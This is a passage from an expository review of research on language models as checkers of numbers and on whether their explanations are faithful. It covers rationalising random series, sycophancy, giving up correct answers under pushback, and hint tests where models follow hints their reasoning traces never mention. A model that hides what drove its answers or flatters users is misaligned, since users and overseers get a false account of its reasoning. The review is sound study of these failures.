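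The series with one wrong term are closer to the work of a checker. In 8, 10, 10, 11, 12, for example, the second term should be 9. A model that answers "each number is one more than the last" has explained the series but missed the error. Across the three types of nearly regular series, success rose from about 39% to 50% when the prompt allowed the answer "random". But according to the published figures, the entire gain came from models calling these series random, which counted as a success. The share of answers that described the numbers correctly fell from about 39% to 37%. Allowing "random" reduced the false patterns models reported in noise, but it did not help them report one wrong value in a nearly regular series. A prompt that mentions the possibility of one wrong term might work better, but the study did not test one.

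Four of the models were versions from April 2025 (GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the fifth was Meta's Llama 3.3. Far stronger models have since replaced them, so the percentages don't describe current systems. The design also has a weakness. Even a random series of five numbers fits some rule, though not a simple one, because a polynomial of degree four or less passes through any five points. With the original prompt, about half of the successes on random series were descriptions that o3 accepted as correct. Anyone building a negative control needs to decide in advance what counts as a real explanation.

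### Theories for signals found by data mining

Finance has a long history of explaining patterns after finding them. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) automated the whole process. They combined items from company accounts into 31,460 candidate signals for predicting share returns. After they removed duplicates and signals with too few shares or too short a history, 17,074 remained. In the simplest test, 7,102 of these showed a statistically significant difference in returns. Stricter ways of forming portfolios and adjustments for known sources of return reduced the number to 183. A comparison with more than 200 published predictors left 96.

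Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote 288 complete academic papers, three about each signal. Each of the three gave a different economic explanation for the same statistical result and cited earlier research, some of which does not exist. The later published version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2026), reports 95 signals instead of 96. According to a summary on Velikov's website, he and Novy-Marx generated four papers for each of these. One explains the signal by the slow spread of information among investors, one by companies' production, and one by consumption. For the fourth, the model chose the theory.

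Novy-Marx and Velikov warn that language models could industrialise HARKing ("hypothesising after results are known"). A theory written to fit a result will fit it, so the fit is no evidence for the theory. When a model can supply three or four theories for one result, the existence of a theory is very weak evidence of why the signal works or whether it will keep working.

However, the project does not demonstrate rationalisation in the strict sense. Every paper concerned a signal that had passed demanding tests, so there were no wrong signals for comparison. A negative control would give the model the report on a signal that failed, or reverse the direction of the returns, and check whether the resulting paper is just as convincing. The model was also told to propose mechanisms that justify the signal and was not asked whether the signal was real.

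Human researchers don't set a high standard for explaining results. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2024), who compared signals from peer-reviewed papers with signals from pure data mining. Both kinds kept only about half of their predictive power in later data, so the theories and peer review behind the published signals had added little.

When the explanation comes before the test, the result can contradict it. In conference slides, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that proposes an accounting signal, tests it on real market data, and revises its ideas. Of the agent's 280 proposals, 270 could run, and 159 of those predicted returns in the expected direction with conventional statistical significance. Only 38 held up when tested against competing signals, and between six and nine survived every filter. An agent that had explained only the 159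 significant results would have appeared able to explain every result. This order is not a complete safeguard, because a model trained on the finance literature may already have information about which signals worked, and this agent could learn from each test before its next proposal.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term narrative bias for coherent causal explanations that the available evidence does not justify. Their example is a summary of a company's earnings call that gives a coherent account of growth but omits scattered warning signs. They attribute the bias to training that rewards fluent, consistent text over a faithful account of conflicting signals. Narrative bias differs slightly from rationalisation, because an explanation of a buy signal can go beyond the evidence even when the signal is right. A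 checker that gave such explanations only for correct signals would still be useful.

Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025 and found that none of the five biases they discuss came up in more than 28% of the papers. This measures how much attention researchers pay to the problem, not how often narrative bias occurs. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) similarly warns that when predictions are made from tables of data, a language model's justification may have no mathematical basis in the model that made the prediction. It also relies on earlier studies for this point.

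### Prior views about companies

A checker may also approve a signal because it agrees with associations from the model's training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested this with 427 large American companies and six language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not one of the six, invented evidence for buying and for selling each share. Every piece of evidence predicted a price change of 5%, up or down. The models received equal amounts of evidence on both sides and had to choose "buy" or "sell". Lee and colleagues repeated each decision ten times in random order and computed a preference score:

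$$\pi = \frac{|N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}|}{10}$$

A score of 1 means the model made the same choice every time. Across industries, Llama 4 Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96, and GPT-4.1 between 0.34 and 0.48. The lower scores are less striking than they look, because ten tosses of a fair coin would average about 0.25. Four of the six models had significantly stronger preferences about larger companies than about smaller ones.

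The researchers then made the evidence uneven. When a model received only evidence against its earlier preference, it nearly always switched. When the evidence was mixed, for example two pieces in favour and three against, it switched much less often. In another test, they compared momentum arguments, which expect a recent price trend to continue, with contrarian arguments, which expect it to reverse. Most models tended to favour the contrarian arguments. Even when the opposing evidence predicted a price change of 15% and the supporting evidence only 5%, most models switched in fewer than 60% of cases.

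Lee and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence that agrees with an existing belief. Unlike a rationalising checker, which gives reasons for any signal, a checker with a contrarian leaning would fault golden crosses in particular, including correct ones. Changing the company's name or the direction of the signal would expose this bias, but showing only wrong signals would not.

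The study measured investment decisions, which had no known right answer, and the models could not abstain. Lee and colleagues also note that the design is unsuitable for reasoning models, which could compare the percentages and calculate the better choice. Doing so would make a model a better checker, but it means the result applies mainly to models that answer without working through the numbers.

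### When a forecast contradicts the data

A checker usually sees the number it has to check, so it may anchor on that number. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*. They simulated a risk level that moves between 0 and 1 and recorded it for 16 minutes. The language model had to predict whether the next value would be above or below 0.5. It received the 16 values or a summary of them in words, and in some versions also a forecast from an external tool. The prompt said the tool had analysed the same observations. The forecast was always wrong, and the observations pointed to the right answer.

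The models were nearly always right when they saw only the observations. When the wrong forecast came after the observations, the accuracy of several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and Google's Gemma 2 fell to near zero. Guessing would have given 50%, so these models were following the forecast against the data. Accuracy improved substantially when the observations came after the forecast. The forecast affected Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B less in either order.

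The researchers also tested cases where the text contradicted the numbers, without a forecast. The Qwen3 models tended to follow the numbers, Llama and Mistral relied more on the text, and Gemma was the most balanced. Most models responded more reliably to timestamps that showed which source was newer than to signs that a source was incomplete or corrupted. A note in the prompt that a data feed is unreliable may therefore have less effect than its writer expects.

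These models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Carletti and colleagues read each choice between "A" and "B" directly from the probabilities of the two tokens, so the models could not reason before answering. The forecast test also lacked cases where the tool was right and the observations were misleading. Trusting a specialised tool can be sensible, but a model that did so would fail every item in this test. The experiment shows that a displayed forecast can override the data, but not how well each model judges when it should.

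*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026), a study of models that trust users over sensors, suggests that splitting numbers into tokens may destroy information about their size. That could explain why some models rely on text, but it fits poorly with the Qwen3 models' preference for numbers.

### Questions, statements and counterarguments

The user's wording can also affect the reply. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions and turned each into ten statements. The statements varied in certainty (a plain claim, "I believe" or "I am convinced"), whether the opinion belonged to "I" or "the user", and whether they affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version. Two language models scored the replies from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery, avoidance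 of disagreement and similar behaviour.

Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to statements with the same content scored higher by 24 percentage points of the scale. Scores rose as the statements expressed more certainty, and were higher for statements worded with "I" than for those worded with "the user". GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than the two newer models.

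The researchers also found that telling the model not to be sycophantic helped, but telling it to turn the statement into a question before answering helped more. The best results came from having a separate model rewrite the statement as a question and pass on only the question. A checker would then receive "Is this 2% right?" instead of "I'm confident this 2% is right."

It is unknown whether the remedy improves verdicts on numbers. The study's questions concerned hobbies, relationships, health and mental health and had no clear factual answer, so replies could be scored for how agreeable they were but not for correctness. In its summary of the study, the UK AI Security Institute lists prompts with a factually correct answer as a subject for future work. Two of the three models under test also scored the replies, and one scored much more harshly than the other, although the analysis adjusted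 for this.

Models sometimes defend false claims even in mathematics, where questions have factual answers. The online article *It agrees because you pushed back* reports the results of BrokenMath, a test of ten models from October 2025. Even the strongest, GPT-5, tried to prove false statements in 29% of cases. A request to prove a false theorem presupposes something untrue, as does a request to explain the regularity in random numbers.

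Users often dispute a model's verdict. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran et al., 2026) measured how often a counterargument makes a model give up a correct answer. Seven models first wrote arguments for the wrong options in 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In a new session, each model answered the question normally. If it was right, it received one of these arguments and answered again.

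The models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate by 7.1 percentage points on average. The rate also varied widely by subject, averaging 20.9% across the models in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in questions about moral disputes. The lower rate in mathematics is mildly encouraging for numerical checks, where an argument for a wrong answer may be easier to refute.

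Models that resisted counterarguments well also wrote some of the most persuasive wrong counterarguments. When the source system is a language model that justifies its output, as in AQuA, a stronger system may make fewer errors, but its justifications may make the remaining errors harder to reject.

Nikeghbal and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the rates may not apply to models that reason before answering. They also challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Such a model would be useless as a checker to someone who pointed out that the contract price was £2,400. Asking "are you sure?" is also a poor way to test a verdict, because the model may change it in response to the pressure. Only new evidence or a fresh calculation shows which verdict was right.

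Presenting the competing arguments together may reduce the pressure on a model to agree. Kim and Khashabi (2025), as described by Nikeghbal and colleagues, found that models often give in to a counterargument in conversation even when they can identify the correct response in a side-by-side comparison.

### Does rationalisation make approval worthless?

One could argue pessimistically from this evidence that, because a language model can justify any signal, a justification does not show that the signal is right. The same would then apply to an approval, which is a signal with a justification attached.

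The argument is mistaken because approving a result involves more than justifying it. A model that can argue for any result may still reject some. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, GPT-5.1 refused only 0.1% of the requests to argue for a wrong option, yet it chose the correct option on at least 89% of the questions when simply asked for the answer.

An approval is uninformative only if the checker approves wrong signals as often as right ones, that is, if its recall equals its false alarm rate. If the checker approves 20% of wrong signals and 90% of right ones, an approval reduces the odds of an error to less than a quarter of what they were, even if every approval comes with a fluent justification.

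The number-series study provides data for this calculation. Suppose a user wants to know whether a series is regular, and half of the series are random. The answer "random" counts as a flag and any proposed pattern as an approval. The four models in the table succeeded on regular series often enough to assume that they approved practically all of those series.

| Model | Random series approved, original prompt | Chance that an approved series is random | Random series approved, "random" allowed | Chance that an approved series is random |
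|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 50% | 14% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 86% | 46% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 45% | 70% | 41% |
| o3 | 72% | 42% | 13% | 12% |

With the original prompt, Llama 3.3's approval of a series was uninformative, because the chance that the series was random was 50% both before and after approval. Adding one sentence to the prompt lowered the chance after approval to 12%. Gemini's approvals were nearly uninformative with both prompts. The value of an approval therefore has to be measured for each combination of model, prompt and task.

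The value of a checker's approval also varies with the type of error. Language models caught many of the wrong numbers in the planted-error tests, where recall reached 81% on spreadsheets and 96% on stroke models. But a good average can hide a type of error that the checker cannot detect. Suppose 1,000 signals contain 25 internal errors and 25 source-dependent ones, which contradict only a document the checker has not seen. The checker flags 90% of the internal errors and 10% of everything else. Internal errors then fall from 2.5% of all signals to 0.3% of approved ones, while source-dependent errors stay at about 2.6%. Approval is therefore no evidence against a source-dependent error, and the checker's explanation would not reveal this.

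A checker can rationalise a mistaken flag as well as a mistaken approval. The DeepSeek model that reported a look-ahead error in a clean backtest cited legitimate lines of code as evidence. A test that includes only wrong items can't detect this. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested whether models would agree with false sums, and acknowledges that it did not include true ones. In preliminary trials, small models that could reject false sums could not consistently recognise true ones, possibly because it is easier to reject 2 million as the sum of 49 and 48 than to confirm 97.

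## What an explanation can be faithful to

Suppose a checker approves the bakery's 2% default probability and writes, "The risk is low because the bakery's debts are small." That sentence may describe the data in the loan file, how the lender's program works, or how the checker computed its verdict.

The explanation is false as a description of the data, because the file lists debts of £480,000. It is true as a description of the source system, since the program received £48,000 and its formula gives 11% once someone enters the right debt. To find out whether it is true of the checker, someone has to rerun the checker with a changed prompt. If the verdict stays "valid" whatever debts the prompt contains, but changes to "error" when someone deletes a line in which a loan officer calls the number routine, then the size of the debts played no part in the verdict.

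Each of these claims needs its own test. A reader can look up the debts in the file, rerun the program with a different debt, or rerun the checker without the officer's line, but passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. The word "faithful" doesn't show which claim is meant. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, point out that some researchers call an output faithful when it agrees with the user's input, while others mean that the stated reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision.

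### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with reasons. If the judge wrongly believes that the reasons describe how the program works, the legal consequences are based on a process that never took place. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

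Correctness is a property of the output and is separate from both. For example, the checker that confirmed a golden cross from uncorrected prices gave a faithful explanation of a wrong verdict.

Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules for testing faithfulness from their definition. People should not judge faithfulness by how good an explanation looks, because anyone who could recognise the model's real process would not need the explanation. A test also should not compare the explanation with the reasons a person would give for the right answer, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer describes the faulty process behind it. An expert who grades a checker's reasons is therefore measuring whether they are convincing or sound rather than faithful.

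An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the wrong answers. But the highlights would not show how the system reached any of its answers.

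Two programs can produce the same output by different steps. To sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one program can add them one at a time and another can multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result, and both return 5,050. This casts doubt on an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match too. The surrogate formulas in Liu and Yang's stroke study were behaviourally faithful to the source systems, but the study did not require their steps to match.

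Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so it will differ from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep finding such inputs and declaring one method after another unfaithful. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. A checker's reasons might be fairly faithful when a total doesn't match its parts, and much less so when the checker has to judge whether a growth rate is realistic.

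### A credit explanation that reversed its evidence

Lenders often explain a complex model with feature attributions. Each attribution is a number that estimates how much one input, or feature, raised (positive) or lowered (negative) the predicted risk in a particular prediction.

SHAP, one of the two most common methods, compares predictions with and without each feature. Suppose a model's average prediction is 20%. Knowing only the loan amount moves the prediction to 50%, knowing only the applicant's income moves it to 15%, and knowing both gives 40%. The loan amount adds 30 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes after income, so its attribution is the average, +27.5. Income contributes −5 or −10 points, which averages to −7.5. Together they account for the 20 points between the average prediction and this one. In general, if $\phi_0$ is the average prediction and $\phi_j$ the attribution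 of feature $j$, the prediction for an applicant $x$ is

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j$$

LIME, the other method, creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to these predictions, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes a credit model that combines five smaller models and was trained and tested on 32,581 loan applications. The system averages rescaled SHAP and LIME scores for each feature and passes the four features with the largest scores to phi-2, a small language model that Microsoft released in 2023. The prompt marks each feature as increasing or decreasing risk and includes the predicted probability, a label such as "high" and the applicant's details. It asks phi-2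 to explain the probability in two or three sentences, but not to check it.

The paper audits one case, in which a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model predicts a 94% probability of default.

| Factor | Attribution | Phi-2's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised risk (+0.330) | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raised risk | Raised risk |
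| Venture purpose | Lowered risk (−0.072) | Raised risk |
| Income | Lowered risk (−0.057) | Raised risk |
| Age | Lowered risk (−0.009) | Raised risk |

The text is fluent and gives the right risk level, but it reverses the direction of three of the four factors it mentions and omits the loan amount, whose attribution was about three times the next largest. Someone who read only the text would conclude that a higher income would have counted against this applicant.

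The paper proposes three automatic checks on the language model's finished text. Every factor in the text must be on the prompt's list (membership), its stated direction must match the sign of its attribution (direction), and the text must mention the largest factor (coverage). Phi-2's explanation fails all three because it cites age, which was not on the list, gets three directions wrong, and omits the loan amount. When a text fails, the lender can use a fixed template instead. To run the checks, a program has to extract the factors and their directions from free prose, which is harder than comparing two signs.

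The membership failure also weakens the paper's claim that phi-2 reversed three of the four drivers it had received. One of the three was age, which was not on the list of four. The list therefore gave no direction for age, and at most two of the reversals contradicted a sign in the prompt.

According to the paper, phi-2 probably relied on prior assumptions about credit, such as that young borrowers are risky and venture loans are speculative. This could explain the mistakes about age and purpose, but not the one about income, because the assumption that a high income is good agrees with the attribution. Perhaps phi-2 presented every factor it mentioned as a reason for high risk because it had been given the label "high". Giving it the same factors with the label "low" would test this, but the paper reports no such test.

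The paper also points to unstable attributions. Across 100 applicants, the sign for income was the same in only 53% of cases. Some of this variation is legitimate, since the effect of income can depend on the size of the loan. The variation is a good reason not to generalise from one applicant to another, but it doesn't explain why a text would reverse the sign for the applicant it describes.

This is a single worked example that came with the system's code, so a failure rate can't be estimated from it. Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters and is far weaker than current models, which may well copy four signs correctly. Still, the example shows that restricting the prompt to computed facts doesn't guarantee that the text will agree with them. The software always took phi-2's most probable token, so repeated runs should return the same reversed explanation.

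Passing the checks would also have limited meaning, because they compare the text with the attributions, which are themselves estimates of what the credit model does. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. On average, the four factors in the prompt carried 72% of the total attribution for an applicant, so a text could pass while ignoring more than a quarter of it. The 94% could be wrong even if the text described perfectly how the credit model produced it, because the model failed the paper's own test of whether its probabilities match observed default rates.

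Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this point more generally. A test of reliability compares a model's predictions with outcomes, and a test of faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. Neither test shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes. Even for a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation, settling that question takes outside evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory. Oh and Jin accept that a good record can justify trusting a model's predictions, but they object to claims about causes.

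In the credit model, for example, a previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 features, because the lender's loan grade already reflects the applicant's credit history. An explanation that left out previous defaults would be accurate about the model, but the applicant would not learn that an old default had worsened the grade. A faithful account of a source system is useful to a checker mainly because it can expose a fault. In some of Liu and Yang's altered stroke models, drowsiness lowered the predicted risk of death. A faithful explanation would show this, and a doctor would recognise the effect as wrong.

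### Criteria for reasons behind a verdict

When the explanation concerns the checker's own verdict, there is usually no list of attributions to compare it with. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four criteria that a reasoning trace should meet. Its main example is a model that computes the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The trace uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm for the third side, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

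| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step changes the answer | Someone replaces "the third side is 13 cm" with its opposite, and the model still answers 30 cm |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning | The prompt contains the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies it and answers 32 cm without mentioning the hint |
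| Completeness | The trace discloses every critical cause of the answer | The model has memorised this triangle, and the trace shows only a calculation |
| Soundness | The steps follow the rules of correct reasoning | The trace gives the third side as 16 cm, then adds 13 cm and arrives at 30 cm |

Completeness requires a record only of the causes that matter, not of every internal operation. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model may really have reasoned badly, but they also describe the four criteria as jointly necessary. For a checker, it makes more sense to leave soundness out of the definition of faithfulness. If a checker approves a drug's price because it mistook an annual figure for a monthly one, the user needs a trace that contains the mistake.

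Researchers often rely on traces without such tests. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 on reasoning traces. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the trace accurately describing the model's computation. This was true of 14 of 35 medical papers and 3 of 13 papers in law and finance.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) start by distinguishing information in the prompt $P$ that reaches the answer $A$ through the trace $C$ from information that bypasses the trace. They require a faithful trace to have three properties.

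A trace is sufficient if it determines the answer. In their notation, $H(A \mid C)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains given only the trace, must be low. "I reviewed all the figures carefully" is insufficient because either verdict could follow it.

Completeness means that the prompt adds almost nothing to a prediction of the answer once the trace is known:

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

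The bakery's checker fails this if the loan officer's line helps to predict "valid" and the trace contains no sign of it.

Necessity means changing the trace changes the answer. If someone edits "the debt figures agree" to "the debt figures disagree" and the checker still returns "valid", its verdict didn't depend on that comparison. Testing for necessity requires intervening on the trace, whereas the other two properties concern statistical relationships between prompts, traces and answers.

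A trace can have some of these properties without the others. If a checker returns "valid" for every item, its traces are trivially complete, because no prompt helps to predict an answer that never changes. They are also sufficient, and only their lack of necessity shows that the stated reasons don't affect the answer.

A trace can meet one set of criteria and fail the other. In the triangle example, the model copies the false hint into its last step and answers 32 cm. The trace now determines the answer without further information from the prompt. If editing the last step also changes the answer, the trace has all three properties that Jia and colleagues require. Barez and colleagues count it as unfaithful, because the reader never learns that the sum came from a hint. Similarly, a checker might copy "debts of £48,000" from a loan officer's email and present the figure as its own finding.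 The information would pass through the trace, but the reader couldn't tell that it came from the email.

They also differ over verdicts with more than one adequate reason. Suppose a checker finds both a wrong debt figure and a wrong interest rate, lists both and returns "error". Reversing either finding alone leaves the verdict unchanged, so a test of causal relevance that alters one step at a time would class both as irrelevant. That result is wrong, since both findings are real grounds for the verdict. Removing both changes the verdict, so the trace as a whole meets the necessity requirement. The step-by-step test is better for a trace with one decisive line and twenty irrelevant ones, because a test of the whole trace would not reveal the padding.

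Even measures of the same property can conflict. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. A measure of necessity based on the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the trace ranked the two models in the same order, but another, based on how much the answer shifts when the model loses access to the trace, reversed it. The comparison involved only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly.

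### Whether a model can explain itself

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the explanations models give on request have no grounded link to the process they describe. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. A real explanation of the process would have to draw on the training data, weights or internal activity behind the original output. Sarkar concludes that the explanation can't reflect this information if the model can't access it when writing the explanation. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't create a grounded link either.

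SHAP and LIME explanations are linked to the model's behavior because they compute attributions from its responses to changed inputs. Sarkar calls a model's explanations of its own output "exoplanations" because they are outside the process that produced the output. He cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had invented was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that they could find it in legal databases. A checker's answer to "Did you really compare the debts?" is likewise another output, not a record of whether it compared them.

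Sarkar's argument rests on the premise that the model has no access to its earlier computation, which is less certain than it seems. When a language model explains an answer in the same session, it can draw on intermediate results from processing the earlier text. It may not use them, or may use them badly, but the way it generates text doesn't make using them impossible. A reasoning trace written before the verdict has a stronger link to it, because the model computes the verdict from input that includes the trace. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that in hard tasks a model can't reach the answer without its trace. Sarkar's argument does establish that a self-explanation isn't guaranteed to be faithful. Experiments that change the prompt or the trace are needed to measure how strong these links are in practice.

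Another reply is that an explanation can provide understanding even if it leaves out or distorts a great deal. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues this for methods such as LIME. Critics object that LIME's simple formula works quite differently from the network it is supposed to explain and sometimes makes different predictions, so it offers only a rationalisation. Fleisher answers that science relies on idealised models, which misrepresent their subject on purpose. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them, but it still helps people understand how gases behave. Barez and colleagues apply the idea to reasoning traces, which can be faithful if they work as idealised causal accounts of the computation.

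This answers the complaint that a trace is too simple, but it doesn't fully answer Sarkar. LIME fits its formula to the network's responses, so the formula approximates that network. Nothing comparable ties a self-explanation to the computation behind a verdict. Someone who defends a checker's reasons as an idealised account first needs evidence that the verdict depends on those reasons, for instance that it changes when the stated reason no longer applies.

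An explanation without this evidence can still help the user check the data. Sarkar notes that users of a system that writes spreadsheet formulas mostly need to know what a formula does, rather than how the language model came up with it. If a checker writes that cell B12 refers to the wrong column, the user can open the cell and see whether it does. The claim about the cell may be true even if something else led the checker to flag it.

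Some simplifications also do harm. *SIDEs* (2024) describes a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. The institute later removed the assumption because it shifted too much of the blame from motorways to farms. The assumption was unacceptable because it distorted the comparison people wanted to make with the model. Inaccuracy alone wouldn't have ruled it out, since the ideal gas law is also false in detail. Similarly, a checker's explanation can safely omit how the hardware rounded its sums, but it has to include the loan officer's remark if deleting that remark changes the verdict.

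## Testing stated reasons by changing the prompt or the reasoning

Rerunning the bakery's checker without the loan officer's remark shows whether its explanation left out a cause of the verdict. Researchers test stated reasons in two ways. In a hint test, they look for causes missing from the reasoning trace. They add something to the prompt that should not matter, then check whether the answer moves towards it and whether the explanation mentions it. In the other test, they check whether the reasons in the trace have any effect. They leave the prompt alone, cut short or alter the trace, and see whether the answer changes with it.

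Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test for reasoning traces in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they put features such as an expert's suggested answer in the prompt, and the models' answers shifted but their traces did not mention the feature. Chen and colleagues applied the test in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

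### Hints that changed the answer

Young extended the test of Chen and colleagues to 12 open-weight models. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. It then answered each question again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. If the answer changed to that option, Young counted the hint as the cause. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace presented the answer as depending on the hint.

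One hint only changed the order of the options and rarely had any effect. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that contained one of them. In 69.7% of these cases, the trace included an acknowledgment of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

Young also scored the traces with a second method, which first searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

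| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

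The two methods' results differ most when the prompt includes a professor's opinion. A keyword search counts any trace that mentions the opinion, even if the trace also includes a statement that the model will work out the answer independently and then ends with the professor's option. Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on the opinion. Both measures are reasonable, but only the second, stricter one shows whether a reader would learn why the answer changed.

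The choice of method may also help explain why Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and Chen and colleagues found 39%. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the newer criterion was broader. A percentage from one hint test therefore isn't a general measure of how honest a model's reasons are.

The low figure for earlier conversations matters to anyone who repeats a check. A user who pastes the checker's previous verdict into a new prompt gives it this kind of hint. If the checker then repeats the verdict, the pasted text may have influenced the result even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

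Users often read only the final answer, not the trace. When Young searched both for keywords, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question naturally leaves out most of the trace. Under either explanation, users who read only the final answer usually wouldn't see the hint mentioned.

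Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, and answers can vary between runs even at temperature zero. If an answer changed to the hinted option because of this variation, a trace that didn't mention the hint would be accurate.

### Why an unmentioned hint can be harmless

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much worse result. In 9,154 trials with 11 models, Mehta added hints that pointed to wrong answers and searched the replies for any mention of them. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials, and Mehta concludes that about 80% of influences go unreported.

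The 20.7% covers all trials with an ordinary prompt, including those where the hint changed nothing, so that conclusion doesn't follow. In one such trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag in the prompt marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. The model correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" and did not mention the tag. Leaving it out did not make the explanation misleading, since the tag apparently played no part in the answer.

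The trials that matter are the 382 in which a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. According to Mehta's published counts, they make up 10% of the 3,819 main-experiment trials that did not ask models to report hints. The models never answered the same questions without a hint, so some of the 382 may be ordinary mistakes.

After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In 99.4% of trials with the ordinary prompt, the model said it had noticed them. Mehta treats this as evidence of deliberate omission, but acknowledges that the question may have prompted the "yes". The hint was also still in the conversation, so the model could find it when asked, whether or not it had affected the answer. Sarkar's argument that an explanation given on request is just another output applies to this reply too.

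The follow-up question also seems to have worked poorly where it was most needed, in the 382 cases where a model followed a hint without mentioning it. Mehta classifies 317 of the follow-up answers as denials and only 65 as admissions. These denials are hard to reconcile with models noticing hints about 99% of the time, unless the models said they had noticed the hint but denied that it influenced them.

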